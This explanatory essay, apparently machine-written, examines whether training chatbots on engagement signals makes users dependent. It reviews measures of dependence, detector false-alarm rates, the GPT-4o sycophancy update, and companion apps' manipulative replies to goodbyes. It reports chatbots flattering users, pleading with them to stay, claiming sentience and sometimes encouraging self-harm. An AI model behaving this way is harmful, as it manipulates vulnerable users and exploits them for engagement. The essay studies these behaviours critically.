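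Weak optimisation may be a temporary obstacle. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm was not much greater than with one or two turns. They attributed this to their method. Researchers have since built better tools for training over longer interactions. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a model to imitate users and then trains a chatbot through whole conversations with that model, though it rewards the chatbot for completing tasks. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) is more relevant here because its simulator learns from large engagement logs. The simulator's predictions improved as the user history it received grew from 10 entries to 150. A company could use such a simulator to train on many simulated reactions without waiting for real ones.

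## What is dependence, and how can it be measured?

A company can't tell whether its training makes people dependent unless it can recognise dependence in real users. A person is dependent on a product if they have lasting difficulty doing without it and are harmed as a result. Heavy use, habit, attachment and over-trust are easier to measure, but each can occur without dependence, so a careless measure will pick up one of them instead.

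### Four cases that look like dependence

A housebound man who spends three hours a day with a companion chatbot is a heavy user, and he would miss it badly. To judge whether he is dependent, we need to know what he has lost by using it. He may have lost nothing if the chatbot replaced three hours of television, but he has lost something that matters if he has stopped answering his sister's calls because the chatbot is less trouble. His log would look the same in both cases. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the similar point that the same amount of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a more central role in managing emotions.

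A habit is something a person does with little thought when a familiar cue comes up. Suppose a woman practises Spanish with a chatbot every morning over coffee. She can skip a week without trouble and her Spanish is improving, so she isn't dependent, even though she practises every day. Now suppose the app counts consecutive days, and at midnight, tired and learning nothing, she does a token lesson to protect a 400-day streak. She finds it hard to stop and continuing does her slight harm, so she is arguably mildly dependent, though more on the streak than on the lessons.

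Psychologists define attachment more strictly than people do in everyday speech. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, lists four functions of an attachment bond. The person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them.

Suppose a company retires the model behind a woman's AI companion, and she cries for a week. Her distress resembles both an addict's withdrawal and grief, and mourning a friend is no sign that the friendship was harmful. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, includes a study of Replika users who felt they were "losing a lifeline" after mass wipes on the app. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests looking at what happens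 afterwards. It hypothesizes that an inability to adapt to the loss of one particular companion predicts lasting distress or trouble in daily life. By that test, six months of missed work would be better evidence of dependence than a week of crying, which is very weak evidence.

Over-trust is accepting a system's answers without enough checking. In research on AI-assisted decisions, reliance becomes over-reliance when the user accepts wrong or harmful output, according to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026). A programmer who pastes in a chatbot's code without reading it trusts it too much, but she isn't dependent if she could still write the code herself. Another programmer might check every line and catch the errors, yet no longer be able to write a working program unaided. It's less clear that this harms her, since few programmers regret being unable to write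 machine code by hand. The lost skill will matter if the service goes down, the price triples, or she gradually loses the ability to spot the errors.

### Asking the person

Many researchers start from six components of behavioural addiction, which the psychologist Mark Griffiths identified:

- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts.
- Mood modification: she uses it to change how she feels.
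- Tolerance: she needs more of it for the same effect.
- Withdrawal: she feels bad when she can't do it.
- Conflict: it interferes with work, relationships or other activities.
- Relapse: she tries to cut down and fails.

Ben keeps opening his companion app after resolving to stop, which is relapse, and his lost sleep counts as conflict. The housebound man might show salience, mood modification and withdrawal, but neither conflict nor relapse. A questionnaire that only added up the components could give the two men similar scores. Conflict and relapse are the components closest to the two parts of dependence, so the answers to questions about them deserve separate attention.

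Chatbots add a further complication because people rely on them for both work and comfort. Nguyen and colleagues describe the LLM-D12 scale as separating "instrumental" dependency, which concerns tasks, from "relational" dependency, which is emotional. We would expect the second programmer to score highly on the first and the grieving user on the second. We would still need evidence of harm alongside a high score on either.

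*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* finds that researchers often adapt scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction, or write their own, and that scales built around addiction symptoms may confuse emotional with functional dependence. Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, call the field fragmented and ask for validated scales made for AI. They also discuss a feeling of "incompleteness" when an AI system is unavailable. Either kind of dependence might produce this feeling. For example, a programmer might have it during an outage on the day of a deadline, and a lonely person might have it every evening.

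A 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which its developers tested on 1,259 people, measures emotional closeness separately from the use of AI in place of human contact. Closeness alone doesn't show whether a person is being harmed. Replacing human contact may be harmful, depending on what contact the person would otherwise have had.

### What self-described addicts report

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), at the University of British Columbia and elsewhere, studied people who already think their chatbot use is a problem. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, they searched Reddit for discussions of chatbots with words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "dependence", and kept 334 posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use.

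Of these entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. Salience appeared in 55% of the 197, conflict in 32%, relapse in 23%, withdrawal in 19% and mood modification in 14%. Tolerance, the remaining component, is not on the list of symptoms. One person repeatedly deleted and re-downloaded the app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else.

Shen and colleagues sorted the entries into three types:

| Type | Entries | Typical pattern |
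|---|---|---|
| Escapist Roleplay | 125 | The user prefers fictional worlds and characters to ordinary life |
| Pseudosocial Companion | 86 | The user treats the chatbot as a close friend or partner |
| Epistemic Rabbit Hole | 13 | The user cannot stop asking questions |

The types may need different remedies. Replacing the chatbot with writing, drawing, gaming or another hobby seemed to suit the role-players, and 18 of 19 such reports called it helpful. Making real connections helped all four people of the companion type who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players. Thirteen people found simply trying to break the habit helpful, and 15 found it unhelpful. These groups are tiny, and people who have recovered may be more likely to write about it.

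Shen and colleagues searched for entries that used the language of addiction and then excluded people who didn't describe themselves as addicted, so their percentages can't show how common addiction is or how often heavy users have no symptoms. People who call themselves addicts can also be expected to describe their experience in terms of cravings and relapses. The study is better evidence that people like Ben exist, and that they get into difficulty in more than one way.

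### Is it an addiction?

AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis, as UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) acknowledges. Sceptics think researchers have been too quick to use the word "addiction". The strongest recent case for this view is a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, which Dolan reported on in December 2026. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

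The review defines attachment and problematic use strictly. Naming a chatbot, confiding in it or enjoying its company does not amount to attachment. Problematic use requires loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite real harm, so relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically a disorder. Without these criteria, researchers could diagnose a disorder in people whose use is harmless, such as someone learning Spanish.

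The review has weaknesses. The researchers lost the records of their original search, so they later checked each included study, and they do not claim to have found every relevant one. Two of the 12 studies had not been peer reviewed. The review covers work from 2010 to 2025, including older robots and scripted chatbots, so it is a better guide to the quality of past research than to the effects of today's companion apps.

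Shen and colleagues see their reports of conflict and relapse as an answer to critics who say nobody has shown real impairment. The reports are evidence against the claim that there are no such cases, but they don't establish a distinct disorder. In 22 of the role-play entries, people mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life. One person had struggled with it long before a chatbot made it worse. For such people, the chatbot may have worsened an existing problem without creating a separate one.

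The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder requires impaired control, growing priority of gaming over other activities, and continued gaming despite harm, typically over twelve months. This suggests that, to get better evidence, researchers would have to follow chatbot users for about that long and check whether depression or loneliness explained their difficulties. But someone can be dependent without having a disorder, and Ben's lost sleep counts as a harm even without a diagnosis.

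### Marking conversations

Questionnaires reach few people, so researchers have tried to find signs of dependence in what users write. Nguyen and colleagues define emotional over-reliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They list 14 behaviours that may indicate over-reliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm that may result from it.

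They applied the list to 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, after removing histories that consisted only of role-play. Three to five people read each history and checked every user message for the 14 behaviours. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of histories but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five histories contained 61% of the messages that showed a behaviour. Harm connected with the chatbot appeared in 12 histories (10.5%).

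The 63.2% is not an estimate of how many people are dependent, because 62% of everything the readers marked was either sharing details of one's private life or treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and Nguyen and colleagues say neither is inherently harmful. Emotional dependence, meaning that the user sought comfort or support from the chatbot itself, appeared in 16 histories. The link between over-reliance and harm also results partly from the labels used. "Dependency" is itself on the list of harms, so emotional dependence will tend to accompany harm almost by definition.

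Compulsive return, the behaviour most relevant to Ben, appeared once. The readers also agreed less about it than about any other behaviour for which the researchers could calculate agreement. Most of the data could hardly have shown it, because among the 63 people whose histories had usable timestamps, the median history covered about a tenth of a day and two sessions. To find compulsive return, a company would need session times over many weeks and some way to learn whether the user had wanted to stay away.

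Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available language models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could find the same behaviours. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the detector flags). For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one version of the detector reached 0.70 and passed a test of balanced performance. The best scores were 0.93 for letting the chatbot judge one's feelings, 0.78 for emotional dependence and 0.70 for treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. Every version missed the one case of compulsive return and all five cases of users saying they did not need to talk to others.

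These scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of many versions tried on the same data. The test sets also contained one true case for every four other messages, a far higher proportion than would occur in practice.

### Why most flagged users would be false alarms

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users (150,000 in every 100 million) and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It looked for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. These criteria are much narrower than Nguyen and colleagues' 14 behaviours, and most people don't use ChatGPT as a companion, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. OpenAI's figure also leaves out programmers who depend on ChatGPT without being emotionally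 attached to it.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 95% of attached users, and a specificity of 95%, so it correctly leaves 95% of other users alone. If OpenAI's estimate is right, a million weekly users would produce these results:

| | Attached | Not attached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 1,425 | 49,925 | 51,350 |

Only 1,425 of the 51,350 flagged users are true cases, or about 3%. In general, with prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the share of flagged users who are true cases is

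$$\frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)}.$$

Catching every attached user would barely change the share of flagged users who are actually attached. Raising specificity to 99.9% would bring that share to about 59%, because the detector would then wrongly flag only about 1,000 people.

The same detector would do much better on a companion app. If 14% of users were attached, about three-quarters of those it flagged would be true cases. (Emotional dependence appeared in 14% of Nguyen and colleagues' histories, though people who donate their chats may not be typical.)

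Rarity also makes prevalence hard to estimate. The detector in the table flags 5.1% of users when the true figure is 0.15%, and it would flag 5% even if nobody were attached. Unless OpenAI corrected for false alarms, it would need a specificity of at least 99.85% to get an estimate as low as 0.15% by counting flagged users. OpenAI gives no error rates for its estimate, but warns that small differences in measurement can change the figure significantly.

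The detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested would have the same problem. If the one for emotional dependence has 78% precision and recall on their test sets, where a fifth of messages are true cases, its precision would drop to about 17% on the full collection, where only 1.4% are. The drop might be smaller, because the researchers deliberately filled half of the negative examples with other over-reliance behaviours, which are harder to distinguish from emotional dependence than ordinary messages are.

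A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second test had the same accuracy and its errors were independent, about 35% of the people flagged by both would be true cases. Two models reading the same affectionate messages would probably make many of the same errors, so asking the user would be a better second check. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a company should demand stronger evidence for more intrusive responses. A mistimed question about whether someone has talked to a friend does little harm, but cutting off the housebound man's companion because of a false alarm could do a great deal.

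### Scoring the chatbot

Developers can also test whether a chatbot encourages dependence without first finding dependent users. *CoMPASS* does this with a simulated user who grows attached. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 plays one of four adults, such as a computer-science student or a recently widowed retiree, and starts with an ordinary request or small talk. Over at most twelve turns, the user then escalates in one of three ways: treating the chatbot as a person, expressing affection, or handing over decisions and letting it replace human company. In a fourth condition the user does all three, and in a control condition none. The researchers ran every combination of user and condition five times on each of eight models, which produced 800 conversations.

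Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored every chatbot reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals, such as whether the chatbot accepted a role as a substitute for people. On each signal, 0 means the reply set a boundary, 1 means it was neutral, and 3 means it actively encouraged the attachment. One Grok model scored 3 for telling a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7".

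The table shows average scores over all five conditions, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

| Company | Model and score | Model and score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.14 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.26 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano: 0.39 | GPT-5: 0.40 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.80 | Gemini 3 Flash: 0.82 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast: 0.82 | Older fast Grok: 0.99 |

When the user escalated in all three ways, six of the eight models encouraged attachment significantly more than in the control condition. The exceptions were the two Claude models. Models from the same company generally behaved alike regardless of size, which suggests that a company's training choices matter more than model size.

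A low score doesn't show that real users will stay independent. Twelve turns with a simulated user are a poor substitute for months of daily conversation. The test also would not detect the programmer's kind of dependence, which develops without affection. To learn whether the scores predict dependence, researchers would have to assign real people to high- and low-scoring chatbots and follow those people over time.

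Claude models did best in a test where Claude Sonnet 4 played the user and was the main judge. Favouritism by the judge probably doesn't explain the ranking, because GPT-5.2 put the eight models in almost the same order when it was the judge. But Claude models may still have benefited from a user played by Claude, and changing the judge can't rule that out.

The judges disagreed much more about the size of the differences. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 52% of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave that score to only 9% and usually gave a neutral 1. The highest-scoring model's average was 7.1 times the lowest when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and 2.4 times when GPT-5.2 was. The researchers also made 24 comparisons between one kind of escalation and the control condition. In 10 of these, the judges disagreed about whether the score had increased significantly, and in 7 they disagreed about whether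 it had gone up or down. A developer who used such scores to decide whether a new version encouraged less attachment could get opposite answers from two judges that rank the models almost identically.

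## What has happened when such signals shaped real products?

For a behavioural signal to make people dependent on a product, three things have to happen. Training or selection on the signal has to change how the system behaves, the new behaviour has to make people use the product more, and the extra use has to leave some of them dependent or harm them in another way. There is evidence for each step, but it mostly comes from different products and different people, so it doesn't establish that all three have happened in any one product.

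### From the signal to the system's behaviour

The best-documented case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, and users immediately complained that the model flattered them absurdly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

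OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that their relative weights shape the result. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

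An invented example shows how adding one reward can weaken another. Suppose the primary reward is 0.8 for a plain reply and 0.6 for a flattering one, while users' ratings are 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings carry 30% of the total weight, the plain reply scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69. If they carry 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so training pushes the model toward the flattering reply even though the primary reward is still higher for the plain one.

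OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the company had no launch test for flattery. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and now calls that the wrong decision. It lists "usage patterns" among the measures it compares in A/B tests but does not say which patterns.

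*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested a handful on users. Four employees told the reporters that people in the test liked the answers from one version, known internally as HH, better and that more of them returned every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep the conversation going. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff about competition and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

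Both accounts describe a training reward for approval, meaning ratings or exchanges that users liked, and neither shows that retention was itself rewarded. If the employees are right, return visits mattered later, when the company chose between finished versions. The October goal shows what managers wanted six months afterwards, not how engineers trained the April model. The case supports the conclusion that a reward for approval probably contributed to flattery in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that good results with users, apparently including more frequent returns, helped the flattering version to launch.

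Even the claim about approval rests on OpenAI's own diagnosis. The company changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison in which it removed only the ratings reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also called the version it restored too sycophantic, so a reward added in April can't explain all of the flattery. Meta's experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, because Han and colleagues varied the weight on hearts and saw the chatbot's manner change.

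Outsiders can usually see only how companion apps behave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played a user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a farewell from a fixed list, 200 times per app. No real user was leaving, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". Two people judged whether each response was emotionally manipulative, for example because it suggested that the user was leaving too soon or pleaded with them to stay.

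| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. De Freitas and colleagues interpret the zero at Flourish, a wellness app, as a sign that a company's aims affect how its app behaves. But the other rates don't match what companies have disclosed about training. Chai, which has published a method for selecting replies that keep people talking, had the lowest rate of the five. Talkie's rate was four times as high, though its maker says it found raw behavioural rewards unsafe and now filters its signals. Chai may have changed its method since 2023. The researchers also picked popular characters on some of the apps, and a character's written personality may explain much of its clinginess.

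Reading more transcripts wouldn't show whether a chatbot was trained on such signals. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used about 47,000 turns of conversation to estimate how three chatbots tend to respond to vulnerable users, and they state that their method cannot recover a platform's training objective. Their data also suggest that a chatbot's behaviour can change without a new reward. In weekly conversations with 110 people over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. Its memory of the earlier conversations is probably a better explanation than retraining.

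Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by 0.95 points a year on a scale from 1 to 10. They suggest that developers rely too much on preferences from single conversations, where a warm manner is most appealing. That may well be part of the explanation, but companies also make chatbots warm on purpose. The OpenAI team that objected to HH had spent years making ChatGPT sound more like a friend.

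### From behaviour to more use

If OpenAI assigned users at random in its A/B test of HH, as companies normally do, something about HH brought people back more often. It may have been the flattery, but HH also had other improvements, so we can't tell from the test. We also can't tell from Chai's randomised tests which qualities of the selected replies kept people talking.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. A language model labelled every message for 28 features, such as romantic interest or a claim by the chatbot to be sentient. Its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement in 77.9% of a sample they checked. The researchers then used the labels to predict how many messages remained in a conversation.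 Romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot was associated with more than twice as many remaining messages.

This sounds more causal than it is. The analysis adjusts for how far through the conversation each message comes, and once that position is fixed, the number of remaining messages depends only on the conversation's total length. For example, a romantic message at the halfway point is followed by 100 more messages in a conversation of 200, and by 20 more in a conversation of 40. So the result shows little more than that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations.

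In the logs, the chatbot also often seemed to follow the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Such responses could keep a user talking, but researchers would have to vary them at random to find out whether they do.

De Freitas and colleagues did this for goodbyes. In their main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. The software then told them to send a goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six responses. They could then leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these responses and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows results from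 both experiments.

| Response to the goodbye | Further time | Further messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Pleads not to be left | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Mentions "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

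All five manipulative responses kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did. The paper's figure of "up to 14×" sounds large because hardly anyone who received a neutral goodbye wrote again. The largest difference in time was 82 seconds.

The promise of one more thing made people curious enough to stay, and the more forceful responses made some angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment was not what kept them there. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative response. In about three-quarters, the user repeated that they were leaving, often politely. One person assured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". A label based on continuation would count these repeated attempts to leave as evidence that the chatbot's response was good.

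In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so people did not need to have formed a bond with Jessie for it to work.

Pleading and pretended restraint kept people a little longer but made them much more inclined to quit (last column of the table), so a company that selected for retention might eliminate both. The promise of one more thing held people longest and did not measurably increase their intention to quit, so optimising for session length would favour it and optimising for retention might not remove it. These predictions rely on what people said about a fictional app after reading one exchange, which may differ from what they would do.

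The experiments have other limits. Participants were paid and said goodbye because the software prompted them to, so many may not have particularly wanted to leave. De Freitas and colleagues also did not measure whether participants talked to a companion more the next day.

In a longer trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and content. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. The gap between text and voice may partly reflect the pace of speech. The comparison between the two voices is less affected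 by this, and the more engaging manner added about 36 seconds a day.

### From use to dependence or harm

Fang and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Participants chose how much time to spend, and their averages ranged from 1 minute a day to almost 28. In the trial's best-known result, which is a correlation, those who spent longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use.

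The analysis adjusts for participants' starting scores, which helps but doesn't rule out reverse causation. Suppose two participants begin the month equally lonely. In the second week, one loses her partner, so she talks to the chatbot for longer and ends the month lonelier. Her figures would look the same if the chatbot had made her lonelier. Another problem is that the researchers took the starting score for dependence after participants had already used the chatbot for a week.

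In the randomised parts of the trial, after adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but these advantages disappeared at high levels of use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones. Adjusting for time weakens the benefit of randomisation, because the version people received affected how long they spent. Someone who spent ten minutes a day on text was further above her group's average than someone who spent ten minutes on voice, so she may have been more inclined to attachment from the start.

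Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising. The study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Kirk and colleagues provide a stronger test of the effect of a chatbot's manner, because they randomly assigned people to warmer and colder versions. They asked participants how sad they felt when conversations ended, and also measured attachment less subjectively by offering them extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the trial. Of these participants, 44% said goodbye. They were about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to these two groups.

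People assigned to talk about emotional matters relied on the chatbot more than those assigned to political topics, by 8.6 points out of 100. Their emotional health was also slightly worse at the end, by 0.06 standard deviations, roughly the difference between being 50th and 48th in a line of 100 people. But they did no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot once, while those who discussed politics did somewhat better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than doing direct harm.

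Because everyone in that trial followed the same schedule, it measured the direct effect of a chatbot's manner on signs of attachment, rather than an effect through how much people used the chatbot.

Studies of people who already use companion apps cover a population closer to the one we care about, but they are harder to interpret. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that a study by Stanford researchers appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 4 August 2026. It covered 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI and 464,687 messages from 237 of them, according to Jenny.gr's *Οι άνθρωποι που χρησιμοποιούν την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για συντροφιά* (2026). People with fewer offline relationships were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. They also tended to be lonelier and less satisfied with life.

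PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) adds that well-being was lower among people with small offline networks who used the chatbots intensively, and among people who were more willing to share sensitive information. The headline goes further than the evidence. Lonely people have more reason to seek out a companion and more troubles to tell it, and one of the researchers, Yutong Zhang, has said that AI may not be causing these people's problems. The study does show that asking people why they use chatbots would miss many relationships, since just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason but half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner.

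Following people over time can help separate cause from effect. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* on the website of an app called Veisund, describes a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. If both effects are real, they could reinforce each other, but something else, such as a bereavement, could still cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Rambler's *Ученые проверили, спасает ли дружба с ИИ от одиночества* reports that posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users on Reddit contained more signs of loneliness and depression than those of comparison groups. But people the researchers interviewed had turned to AI when they were lonely, grieving or going through a break-up.

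### Taking the chatbot away

Deciding at random who uses a chatbot avoids reverse causation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 active ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. One group gave up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other for one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the other group, met more people face to face and spent more time socialising. It was still less lonely two weeks after resuming AI use.

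This is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use can harm people socially, and reverse causation is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. The study still needs repeating. If giving up AI had no effect, a difference in loneliness at least this large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred, which is not very rare when a study measures several outcomes. The participants also knew they had given up AI, and may have made plans to fill the time.

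Participants explained that without AI, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to it. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them. This explanation has little to do with clinginess, since a chatbot that never flattered users or urged them to stay could displace a colleague just as well. The result is still relevant to behavioural rewards, because if use itself displaces company, any signal that increases use may increase this harm. But the trial measured loneliness, and a person can be lonelier without being dependent. To show dependence, we would also need to know whether people who gave up AI had struggled to do without it.

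### What people get from it

AI companions can also help people. Moen reports that in short experiments, a session with one eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Julian De Freitas found in earlier work that chatbots made people feel less lonely, and he tells Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that companies could in theory provide such benefits without the manipulation. But someone can feel relief after a session and still be lonelier a year later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions improved people's mood in the moment, but the improvement shrank over the month.

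Whether someone is worse off also depends on what they would have had instead. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 Americans who use general chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Several had stopped therapy because of the cost, and others didn't want to burden their friends. They valued having something that would listen immediately and without judgement. Some also described becoming dependent, and kept using the chatbots although they knew the risks. For a person who can't pay for a therapist, a chatbot that encourages some dependence may still be the best help available. The study is too small to show how often that is true.

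Dependence and satisfaction can also occur together. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of people who use companion chatbots, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. The two groups that scored highest for problematic use were those the researchers call "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users".

Some of the harm to attached users comes when a company changes the product. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes a study of 54,861 Reddit posts around two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and from 20% to 33% after OpenAI released GPT-5, a colder and less flattering model, in August 2025. Some people wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. These posters are probably among the keenest users, and the researchers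 did not assess anyone's mental health. But a company that has fitted its chatbot to what people respond to may not be able to reverse those changes without hurting some users, and it may also lose business. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the message that introduced OpenAI's goal of 5% more daily users included a complaint that the safer model wasn't connecting with people.

The most serious reports are of mental health crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had one during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, and some would have a crisis while using it however it responded, so this count can't show how many crises it caused. But a chatbot can make a crisis worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that when users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot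 discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Some of the people involved used chatbots for many hours a day, but a dangerous response can do harm in a single conversation, without any dependence, and a company could train such responses away while keeping its incentive to maximise use.

The link from a chatbot's behaviour to more use has the best support, because the goodbye experiments tested it directly, though only within one sitting. We know less about how signals shaped particular products. The GPT-4o update is a single case in which several things changed at once, and the reward was approval rather than session length or retention. The link from use to dependence is the weakest. Zhao and colleagues randomised use and measured loneliness, and Kirk and colleagues randomised the chatbot's manner and measured attachment,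 but none of these trials both randomised how much people used a chatbot and measured whether they became dependent on it.

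## What would a training penalty for compulsive use require?

A company that rewards its system for use could subtract a penalty when that use is compulsive. The system would then earn reward for bringing back Anna, who enjoys her evenings on the app, and lose reward for bringing back Ben, who has resolved to stop. The mathematics is standard, but it is hard to get a trustworthy number to subtract.

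### Two ways to write it

One form subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t - \lambda h_t)\right].$$

Here π is the policy, and $E_\pi$ is the average over the users who encounter it. On day *t*, $r_t$ is the reward for use, for example 1 if the user visits and 0 otherwise, and $h_t$ is the measured harm. *T* is the number of days. The penalty weight λ is the reward subtracted for each unit of measured harm.

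The other form leaves the reward alone and caps the harm at a level *d*:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right] \le d.$$

In the earlier ten-day example, policy A held a user's dependence *h* at 0.1, while policy B raised it to 0.8 and got more visits. If we count each day's *h* as that day's harm, the ten-day total is 1.0 under A and 5.2 under B.

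| Penalty weight | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.30 | 6.56 |
| 0.2 | 5.10 | 5.52 |
| 0.3 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 4.90 | 4.48 |

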